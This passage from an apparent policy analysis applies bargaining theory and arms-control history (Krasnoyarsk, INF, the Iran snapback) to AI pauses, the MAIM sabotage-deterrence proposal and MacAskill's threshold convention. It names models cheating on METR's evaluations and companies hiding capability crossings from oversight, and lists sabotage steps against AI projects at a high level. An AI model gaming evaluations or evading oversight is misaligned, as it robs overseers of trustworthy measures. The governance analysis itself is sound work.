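Here *r* is the rate at which the two states discount the future, Δ is the time it takes to detect and answer cheating, and *a* is what a cheater gains per unit of time. Without cooperation, the states lose *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the deal gives them benefits of *z* and 1 − *z*. Because *r* and Δ are multiplied, detecting and answering cheating twice as fast makes up for discounting the future at twice the rate. For an AI agreement, an inspection that takes 11 weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, adds 11 weeks to Δ. Faster AI research also raises *a*, because a cheater can gain more in the same period.

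While they bargain, each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Let *x* and *y* be the values to one state of its better and worse deals. If they do not agree at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The smaller *r* is, the longer the delay, because states that care more about the future gain more from the better deal and lose less by waiting for it. In an example where the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year, Fearon finds a 63% chance of agreement within a year, even in the least efficient equilibrium. At a discount rate of 5%, by the same formula, that chance would fall to 39% and the expected delay would double from one year to two.

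This favours negotiating a temporary measure first. In the model, states agree sooner when cooperation brings only short-lived benefits, because holding out uses up a larger share of them. A treaty that permanently divides access to advanced AI would give states much more to bargain over than a ninety-day pause would. A series of short pauses would lose some of this advantage if both governments expected the first to set the terms for the rest.

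In Fearon's model, the state that suffers less from having no agreement can hold out longer, so it matters who has to stop work during the talks. Stopping both sides removes the reward for delay only if the pause hurts both.

Deadlines help when the negotiators can't easily move them. Fearon describes the Kennedy Round of trade talks, in which governments made their main concessions in 1967 just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. A treaty that set a deadline for AI talks would need to make it hard to extend. It could perhaps do this by making a halt indefinite if the deadline passed, though that would favour the side that wanted a halt.

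Fearon uses the model to reinterpret the early Cold War. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Both sides could have gained by ending the arms race, but Dulles thought waiting would bring better terms. A government convinced that its lead in AI would keep growing could make the same argument.

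Bargaining may not always go this way, because Fearon's model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can propose many. He acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer in that case, and that some models predict immediate agreement. He also warns against drawing conclusions only from serious negotiations, because states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable may sign something vague or never negotiate. If he is right, international statements on AI red lines may lack detail because states doubt that an agreement could be enforced, as well as because they disagree about the lines.

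### An illustration: halt first or talk first

The numbers in this example were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real risks. A test raises an alarm that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the alarm has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each day of continued development carries a 1% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 units. Talks last 30 days, like the one-month convention that one proposal would call after a crossing, and remove the danger when they end. A halt removes the danger immediately but causes a loss of 1 unit a day.

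If the alarm is true and development continues during the talks, the chance of a disaster in that time is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The expected loss from continuing is therefore 0.2 × 0.26 × 1,000, or about 52 units, compared with 30 for halting first. The two losses are equal when the probability that the alarm is true is about 0.12. Below that, continuing development during the talks has the lower expected loss.

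Out of a hundred such alarms, eighty would be false. Halting every time would cost 3,000 units, most of it from halting models that had not crossed the threshold. Talking every time would let about five disasters happen, at a cost of about 5,200 units. Halting first can therefore be right on average and still look like a mistake in most cases, which would make the policy hard for a government to maintain.

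The ranking is sensitive to the numbers:

| Assumption changed | Talk while development continues | Halt first | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 30 | Halt first |
| Alarm has a probability of 0.1 of being true | 26 | 30 | Talk |
| Daily risk is 0.5% | 28 | 30 | Talk |
| Halt costs 2 units a day | 52 | 60 | Talk |
| Talks last 180 days | 167 | 180 | Talk |
| Disaster costs 10,000 units | 521 | 30 | Halt first |

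The length of the talks matters because the losses from a halt grow every day without limit. The expected loss from continuing cannot exceed 200 units, which is the loss from the disaster multiplied by the probability that the alarm is true. With the original numbers, negotiating without a halt leads to smaller expected losses once the talks last more than about 160 days. If Fearon is right that states bargain longer over a lasting settlement, an automatic halt that continues until they reach one could cause very large losses.

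The decision also depends on who makes it. Suppose the company pays the whole cost of the halt but would bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster. It would weigh about 5 units of damage against 30 for the halt and carry on, even though halting is better overall. This is a reason to take the decision away from the company, but not necessarily to make it automatic, because a regulator that counted all the damage would choose to halt.

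#### If companies hide crossings

The comparison so far assumes that companies report every crossing, but a company that knows a halt will follow has a reason to hide crossings. It can do this without lying, by testing late or calling an alarming result preliminary.

Suppose that hidden crossings run for 180 days before anyone discovers them, and that fear of a halt is the only reason for hiding them. Each hidden alarm then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰) × 1,000, or about 167 units. If a share *h* of the alarms is hidden, the average cost of a policy of halting first is

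30(1 − h) + 167h

This reaches 52 units when *h* is about 16%. Above that, halting first is the worse choice, even though a halt is still the better response to any alarm a company reports.

The comparison depends on how much additional concealment the halt causes. If companies would hide 10% of alarms even when the only response was talks, halting first would remain the better policy until they hid about 24% under that policy. Faster discovery would raise this limit. If companies hid nothing under a policy of talks, the limit would rise from 16% to about 36% if outsiders found hidden crossings after 60 days instead of 180.

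Penalties can change the company's choice. If the company bears the whole cost of the halt, it loses 30 units by reporting a crossing. If outsiders discover one in four hidden crossings, reporting is the better choice for the company only if it would lose more than 120 units in total when caught. Another option is to pause every new frontier model, whatever its test results. A company could not avoid such a pause by hiding a bad result, but it might still avoid it by hiding the model itself.

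#### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's simplifications could affect the result. It leaves out rivals, who might catch up during a halt or ignore it. It assumes that talks always succeed and that a halt removes all the danger, although a halt on training could leave a dangerous AI system running. It also assumes that hidden and reported crossings are equally likely to be dangerous, but companies might be most tempted to hide the worst ones.

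The model also leaves out factors that favour halting. It does not count Kydland and Prescott's effect, in which a company stays below the threshold because it expects a halt if it crosses. It assumes that nobody learns anything during the talks. If five days of further tests could show that an alarm was false, the parties could lift the halt at a cost of 5 units instead of 30. A single figure for the cost of a disaster may be misleading if people could never recover from it.

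In theory, halting first looks better when alarms are reliable, danger grows quickly, talks are short and companies can hide little. But theory can't establish whether the daily risk after a real crossing would be 1% or one in a million. The tests in the previous section measure what AI models can do, and nobody has a record of past AI disasters to calculate how often a given capability leads to one. A government that uses a theoretical model therefore has to choose these values itself, and officials who favour a halt will probably choose different ones from officials who oppose it.

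### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't get its rival to agree to a halt may try to impose one. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind it. Their main concern was superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks.

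*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to such a system might develop weapons that defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully. More generally, according to the political scientist Tingley, an actor that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The more the weaker side values the future, the more reason it has to choose a costly conflict now.

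MAIM therefore tries to solve Schelling's problem without tying anyone's hands. A state that expects a rival to dominate it would want to carry out its threat when the time came. Each state decides for itself when to act, so the response is neither automatic nor negotiated, although states could negotiate about the limits. The possible steps run from quiet to violent:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's AI projects.
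2. Covert operations degrade its training runs.
3. Cyberattacks disrupt its data centres.
4. Physical attacks destroy the equipment.

States would explain this escalation procedure to each other in advance and threaten the most severe steps against the riskiest work. The proposal also calls for data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and for more openness about what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a basic version needs no new treaty, but more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They hope the threat of sabotage will push rivals towards such an agreement.

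#### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a state can recognise a nuclear attack on its territory. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them.

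Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does set a line, at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also influence behaviour. If talks leave any doubt, an early and limited act of sabotage can show that a state has gone too far.

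The cyberattack example does not show that the nuclear threat is the reason nobody has shut down the American power grid. A grid shutdown is also much easier to recognise than a change in who designs AI experiments. A line at full autonomy would miss major changes that come before it, such as Anthropic's recent acceleration, which happened with human researchers still in charge. A rival that waited for full autonomy might wait too long, but if it acted sooner it would be enforcing a line nobody had agreed on.

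How much this matters depends on how quickly a recursion would proceed. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that one might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that if the threshold proved too late, better transparency would let states agree on earlier ones. States could do so only if they had built the means of checking before the recursion began.

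#### Could a state see the project and stop it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could find and damage a leading project. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large data centres, which give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground. Many laboratories have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

But a data centre that is easy to see from a satellite could look much the same whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers. Spies inside the company might be able to tell which it is doing, as long as nobody discovers them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict but attribute this to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They propose checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. These measures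 could address the problem, but they would require much of the cooperation that a basic version of MAIM was supposed to do without.

Sabotage might also fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by Abecassis and by a group of critics led by Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well race and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give others grounds for stronger action. Their reply shows how sabotage could slow a determined state, but their belief that no state would persist in the face of such a response is a judgement about leaders. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising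 strategy that might slow progress, but finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently.

#### What if a state strikes by mistake?

An attacker may misjudge how close its rival is to the threshold. If a state attacked after every alarm like the one in the illustration, four out of five attacks would hit a project that had not crossed the threshold. If the other side retaliated, the harm would be much greater than 30 days of lost work.

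Rehman and colleagues raise this danger of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have the same fears and the same ability to attack without MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular communication would make mistakes less likely. Their reply is fair if the alternative to MAIM is an uncontrolled race between states already willing to attack, but it is weaker if the alternative is a verified halt, or if MAIM itself leads more governments to prepare for sabotage and regard it as normal.

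Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that victims could identify their attackers reliably enough for deterrence to work as it does with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by disrupting a project before it becomes a threat, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who attacked. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Attacking in secret might make retaliation less likely, but it would also weaken the warning to the target, whose engineers may blame a failed training run on a software fault. A government may also blame the wrong rival and retaliate against it.

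*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Yet developers' safety frameworks call for tighter information security as models become more capable, partly to prevent model theft. A laboratory left vulnerable to sabotage by a rival government would probably also be easier for criminals to steal from.

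## Evidence from history: how arms agreements handled breaches

A state is more likely to consider sabotage when it has no agreed way of dealing with a rival's breach. Since 1963, nuclear-armed states have tried several arrangements, ranging from requiring only a warning, with no agreement on what came next, to restoring sanctions unless a vote stopped them.

### Warnings with no prescribed response

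The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced the United States and the Soviet Union that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It was a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

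The hotline had no fixed trigger, and a message did not oblige the recipient to do anything. *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an American working paper of December 1962 which argued that the two sides need not list in advance every situation in which they might use the link. The proposed link was meant for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to prevent a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again during the war of 1973.

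The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed in September 1971, required each state to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war. The state that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Each state also had to warn the other if its missile-warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference and this could create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a state could send or request information, but did not have to.

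The 1971 agreement had triggers, but each government judged for itself whether one had occurred. That may be enough for accidents, because neither side wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. It is less useful against a deliberate breach, because the government that knows most about the breach has a reason to keep quiet. In September 2026, US officials announced that the United States and China plan a similar communication line for AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*).

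### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Large radars take years to build, so if one side started building one in the wrong place, the other would have years of warning that a banned defence might follow.

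Suspected breaches went to a Standing Consultative Commission, with one commissioner from each side. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) that founded the commission required at least two sessions a year, and more if either commissioner asked. The commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. It also had no deadline for settling disputes. A dissatisfied state could raise the matter at the treaty's review, held every five years, or withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

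According to an account of the treaty published by FAS, every early case the United States raised was resolved, either because the Soviet activity stopped or because further information settled American concerns. Handling these disputes in private may have helped, since neither side had to admit a mistake publicly.

The commission had much less success with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American intelligence first detected it in July 1983, and the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that it broke the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

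The Soviet military may have chosen the inland site to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control historian Michael Krepon, draws on the memoirs of two Soviet experts. By their account, a permitted site in the far north would have cost more because it had brutal weather and no infrastructure. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty, but his government continued to deny it for almost three more years.

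By the summer of 1988 President Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which would legally allow the United States to suspend some or all of the treaty. A staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988) gives the case against this. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and declaring a breach and then not acting might look weak. The United States had therefore spent five years pressing its complaint without deciding what it would do if the Soviet Union refused. In August the White House told the Defense Department to start preparing possible responses, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

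Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1987. At the treaty review in August 1988, the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, suggested blocking the radar's beam so that it could only track objects in space, and letting Americans inspect the result. He later raised the possibility of running it jointly. He also mentioned a faction in the Kremlin that strongly opposed destroying it. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that the Americans rejected every offer short of demolition because none restored the warning time the treaty was meant to provide. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the US government added that even a complete freeze on construction would not correct the violation, and that it could not sign any new treaty on strategic or space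 weapons while the radar existed.

In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Americans that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose.

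The Soviet Union complied six years and three months after the radar's discovery, and the commission probably deserves only part of the credit. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted a treaty cutting long-range nuclear forces, and the radar was an obstacle to it. Giving up the radar was also a fairly small loss, because the Soviet Union had never finished it.

### The missile dispute that ended a treaty

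The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit specified sites at short notice, but these inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence and on the Special Verification Commission, where the two governments could discuss complaints.

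The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008 and began telling members of Congress in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report (2014), the United States first complained to Russia in May 2013. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile.

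The evidence was hard to present because it depended on combining two kinds of test. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed if the weapon was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

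Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). It acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its Russian designation, 9M729, and then maintained that the missile's range was too short to break the treaty. Russia also alleged that American missile-defence launchers could fire banned missiles.

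The United States and Russia met more than 30 times about the missile. The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. Between those two meetings, Russia began to deploy the missile. In December 2017 the United States added some pressure by researching a missile of its own and imposing economic measures on the Russian organisations involved. It promised to drop both if Russia complied.

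The United States set deadlines only at the end of the INF dispute. On 4 December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to comply, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2019). In January Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States answered Russia's complaint about US launchers. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missile, and on 2 February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019*, Pompeo (2019) called this notice period a final opportunity for Russia to comply. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty lapsed.

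Both deadlines held, so lax enforcement of them can't explain the failure. A deadline puts pressure on a state only if the state dislikes what happens after it passes. Missing this one freed both sides from the ban, which Russia's generals may well have preferred. Krepon suspects that they wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987, and that the withdrawal also let the Pentagon pursue missiles it had given up, though he calls this speculation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia later offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles, then abandoned it in August 2025, citing American plans to deploy them.

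### Iran: sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the default outcome would hurt a state accused of a breach. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, including a cap of 300 kilograms on its stockpile of low-enriched uranium. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union lifted sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked whether Iran kept to the limits.

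The text of the agreement set out these steps for a complaint:

1. A Joint Commission of all the parties had 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any party could then refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Alongside this step or instead of it, either side in the dispute could ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
3. If the dispute continued, the Joint Commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
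4. A party that was still dissatisfied, and regarded the matter as "significant non-performance", could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, six earlier resolutions against Iran applied again.

The whole sequence would take 65 days, though the parties could extend each of the first two steps by consensus.

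Under the last step, known as snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. The Council set this rule in Resolution 2231, which it adopted in July 2015 to give effect to the agreement. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States could block one that would keep sanctions lifted. If restoring sanctions had required a resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

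#### From the first breach to September 2025

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was within the limits. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the 300-kilogram cap on its enriched uranium stockpile. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but let talks continue. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, above the agreed limit of 3.67% and close to weapons grade.

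The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, most of them arguing that a state that had left the agreement could no longer enforce it. The Council's president took no action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, and other governments acted as if they had not. Even a response that needs no further vote depends on states accepting that it was validly triggered.

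In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors lost access to them. On 28 August the three European governments notified the Security Council. Their power to do so would expire on 18 October, ten years after the agreement took effect. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

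Under pressure from the deadline, Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September on steps towards new inspections, but the Europeans thought this was not enough. Ten days later, a resolution to continue the relief failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine votes to pass, so nobody had to use a veto to block it. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

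Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions as invalid, and in October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. In November the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo arrangement in response. The rule had brought the sanctions back on schedule, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them, and two months after the sanctions returned, the inspectors still could not account for the uranium.

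The mechanism took 30 days once the Europeans triggered it, but they did so more than six years after the first breach. They had reason to hesitate, because Iran had declared in the agreement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The threat could therefore be carried out only once, and doing so might end what was left of the deal. A milder default, such as restoring one set of sanctions at a time, might have been easier to use early.

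### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who judged | Steps and deadlines | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963, and accident agreement, 1971 | None for the hotline; specified nuclear incidents for the agreement | The state sending the warning | Immediate warning under the 1971 agreement; nothing fixed afterwards | Immediate, if the state complies | The hotline carried messages in the wars of 1967 and 1973 |
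| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radar in a forbidden place | Each government for itself | Two private sessions a year; a review every five years; no deadline for a settlement | Six years and three months from discovery to admission | The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar |
| INF Treaty | Land-based missile of a banned range | Each government for itself | Commission on request; at the end, 60 days and then six months' notice | Eleven years from first signs; six years and three months from first complaint | Russia kept the missile and the treaty lapsed |
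| Iran agreement | Breach that a party considered significant | Inspectors established the facts; any party could complain | 35 days of dispute steps, then 30 days in the Security Council | Six years and three months from first confirmed breach; 30 days from notice | Sanctions returned; inspections did not |

It is a coincidence that the same interval appears three times, and the match depends partly on where one starts counting. Disputes that a commission settled quickly and in private left a much smaller public record, so these cases probably make consultation look slower than it usually was.

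### How far the comparison with AI holds

Six years is far too long for AI. If Anthropic's models kept improving at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, six years and three months would bring nearly twelve years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Even the 65 days in the Iran agreement would bring about four months' worth, or 21 months' worth if the models improved at ten times the earlier rate.

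The older disputes could drag on because delay did limited harm. An unfinished radar could not guide interceptors, and James Mattis, the US defence secretary, judged in 2017 that the Russian missile would give Moscow no "significant military advantage". The ABM Treaty's negotiators had also chosen a threshold that a country would cross years before it had a working missile defence. The closest equivalent in AI is a limit on computing power. If the threshold were instead AI that already does most of the work of building its successor, there would be much less time to respond.

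#### Who controls the project

In these cases the accused government controlled the radar, the missile or the uranium. A government accused over an AI model might have to get the facts from a private company, and might lack the legal power to stop the company. But state control did not guarantee that diplomats knew the truth. If Shevardnadze's account is right, the Soviet military misled its own leadership for years about a state-funded project. Diplomats speaking for a company they do not control could also unknowingly repeat false claims.

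A commission that meets in private could discuss a model's test results without revealing to competitors how the company built it. But outsiders with technical knowledge would have little chance to challenge a weak explanation. The Soviet Union was able to repeat its cover story for years in such a commission.

#### What outsiders can see

Shevardnadze said the Krasnoyarsk radar station was as big as an Egyptian pyramid. Its location and the direction it faced were enough to establish the breach, without anyone having to work out how Soviet officers intended to use it. Enriched uranium is easier to hide, but inspectors with access can weigh it. Computing power is similar, because inspectors can count chips.

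Thresholds based on what a model can do are more like the INF dispute. By the end, both governments agreed that the missile existed but disagreed about how far it could fly. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's canister, but they could not determine the missile's range by looking at it. Visiting a data centre likewise does not reveal what a model can do. Disagreement over METR's time horizons is even harder to settle, because the INF Treaty set its limits in kilometres, whereas METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

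#### What can be undone

The United States refused to accept a construction freeze at Krasnoyarsk, and the same reasoning applies well to AI. A freeze would have left most of a radar standing, and a halt on training would leave the existing model able to do research. To reverse the breach, the company would have to delete the model, or at least stop running it. Even deletion would leave any stolen copies and any successors the model had already helped to design, and the company's researchers would still know how to build it. Iran's engineers likewise still knew how to enrich uranium after the country shipped most of its enriched stock to Russia in 2015.

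Snapback also relied on sanctions that the Security Council had already adopted against Iran between 2006 and 2010, so the negotiators in 2015 only had to agree on when the sanctions would return. For AI, governments would first have to write the restrictions that take effect by default and decide who would bear the burden. Restored sanctions fell mainly on Iran, but a halt on all frontier development would harm the state that complained as well as its rival, which could make complaints rarer.

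An agreement could copy the Iranian arrangement more closely by giving each state something to lose. Suppose states that accepted inspections could buy advanced chips from one another, and that sales stopped 30 days after a complaint unless the members voted to continue them. The accused state would have a reason to settle quickly, and its allies could not veto the cutoff. But the chips it had already bought would keep working, so inspectors or remote controls would still have to stop the model.

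## Proposals to convene talks when a threshold is crossed

None of these agreements made both sides stop the disputed work while they argued about it. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-author of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, proposes such a pause for AI in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. Under his plan, the United States would promise in advance to pause, but the outcome of the talks would be left open. He calls the plan a very high-level sketch and does not currently intend to research it further.

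### A month's pause and a convention

By an intelligence explosion MacAskill means a period in which AI makes technology, including AI itself, advance far faster than before. His plan has five steps:

1. Planners set a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. They choose benchmarks as guidelines, which could include AI test scores, investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators.
2. A panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed the threshold. The benchmarks inform the panel but do not bind it.
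3. If the panel finds a crossing, the United States pauses frontier AI development for a month, as it promised to do.
4. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
5. The delegates draft treaties on matters that little or no law yet covers.

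MacAskill names nine subjects for these treaties, including limits on AI development, the rights of digital beings, resources in space, new weapons of mass destruction, and the protection of democracy once machines can staff the army and the police. He adds a tenth category for problems nobody has thought of yet. He expects that the United States would still have the final say, because he doubts that a more equal arrangement is politically feasible. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, when membership was partly a reward for opposing the Axis powers and the United States wrote almost all of the Charter.

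The pause is automatic once the panel has ruled, but the panel must use judgement to reach its ruling. This gives some protection against a faulty benchmark. It also means governments would fight over who sits on the panel, a question MacAskill leaves open.

The proposal has a bigger gap at the end of the month. The delegates could extend the convention if they clearly needed more time, but the American promise covers only one month. If the delegates reach no agreement, American companies can resume work on day 31, so a US government that wanted them to resume would have little reason to compromise.

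### Why wait for the threshold?

MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover or another catastrophe, and before any one country is far more powerful than the rest. Rivals could then still pressure the leader by threatening to steal its weights or algorithms, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. But he also wants it late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be very near, and for AI systems to substantially help the delegates. He adds that a declared starting point gives politicians and campaigners something to act on, which a gradual acceleration does not.

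There may be little time between the point when AI can help delegates negotiate and the point when it is too late for talks, because a system that can help them think through space law can probably also do a good deal of AI research. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, a panel that delays its decision by four months will be ruling on models that can handle tasks twice as long.

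Some questions may be better settled much earlier. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose that states adopt a general convention as soon as possible and add protocols on particular dangers. They argue that states are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share the wealth from AI if they make it before anyone has gained that wealth. The same should be true of a promise to share power, because a government can't be sure years ahead that its own companies will lead, but will know by the time the panel rules.

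MacAskill considers early regulation the most compelling alternative to his plan, but argues that it would lose the help of better AI, a clearer view of what is coming, and the wider concern that a visible intelligence explosion would create. He also thinks that scheduling a convention would encourage early work, since much of a new country's constitution is often drafted well before its constitutional convention meets. This seems right, and it makes the two approaches compatible. States could agree on principles and institutions now and leave the limits on particular systems to the convention.

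A reader who commented on the Forethought note pointed out that most world leaders don't expect an intelligence explosion, so some might promise major concessions because they think they will never have to make them. Such promises would be easy to obtain, but governments that had never taken them seriously would be poorly prepared to keep them.

### Would the United States keep its promise?

MacAskill gives several reasons why a country in the lead might pause, even though it could expect to gain enormous power by carrying on. He argues that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack first. He also thinks leaders would be uneasy about an upheaval in which they might lose their own positions. Finally, he argues that ideology drives leaders as well as national interest, and that the United States would be giving up only a small part of an enormous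 gain in wealth.

The point about rivals is the most convincing, but it holds only if they can do damage, and the debate over sabotage left that in doubt. The argument about wealth is weaker, because a government that believes it is giving up military superiority won't regard the loss as small, however rich everyone becomes.

None of these answers binds a president who inherits the promise from a predecessor. Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that such a president would be tempted to break it once the model existed. MacAskill suggests that computer scientists could deter this by forming a union and agreeing to continue machine-learning research after the crossing only if the United States abides by the plan. A strike would hurt a laboratory that depends on its researchers. But AI will probably be taking over much of their work when the threshold is crossed, so they would be losing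 their bargaining power just when they needed it.

#### Theft during the pause

A pause would give countries that are behind another month to steal the leader's model weights. MacAskill thinks they would gain more by joining the convention. That would be a good enough reply if they had to choose between the two, but a state could pause its own projects and send delegates while its spies kept working, and it would lose its seat only if it were caught.

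#### Treaties without force

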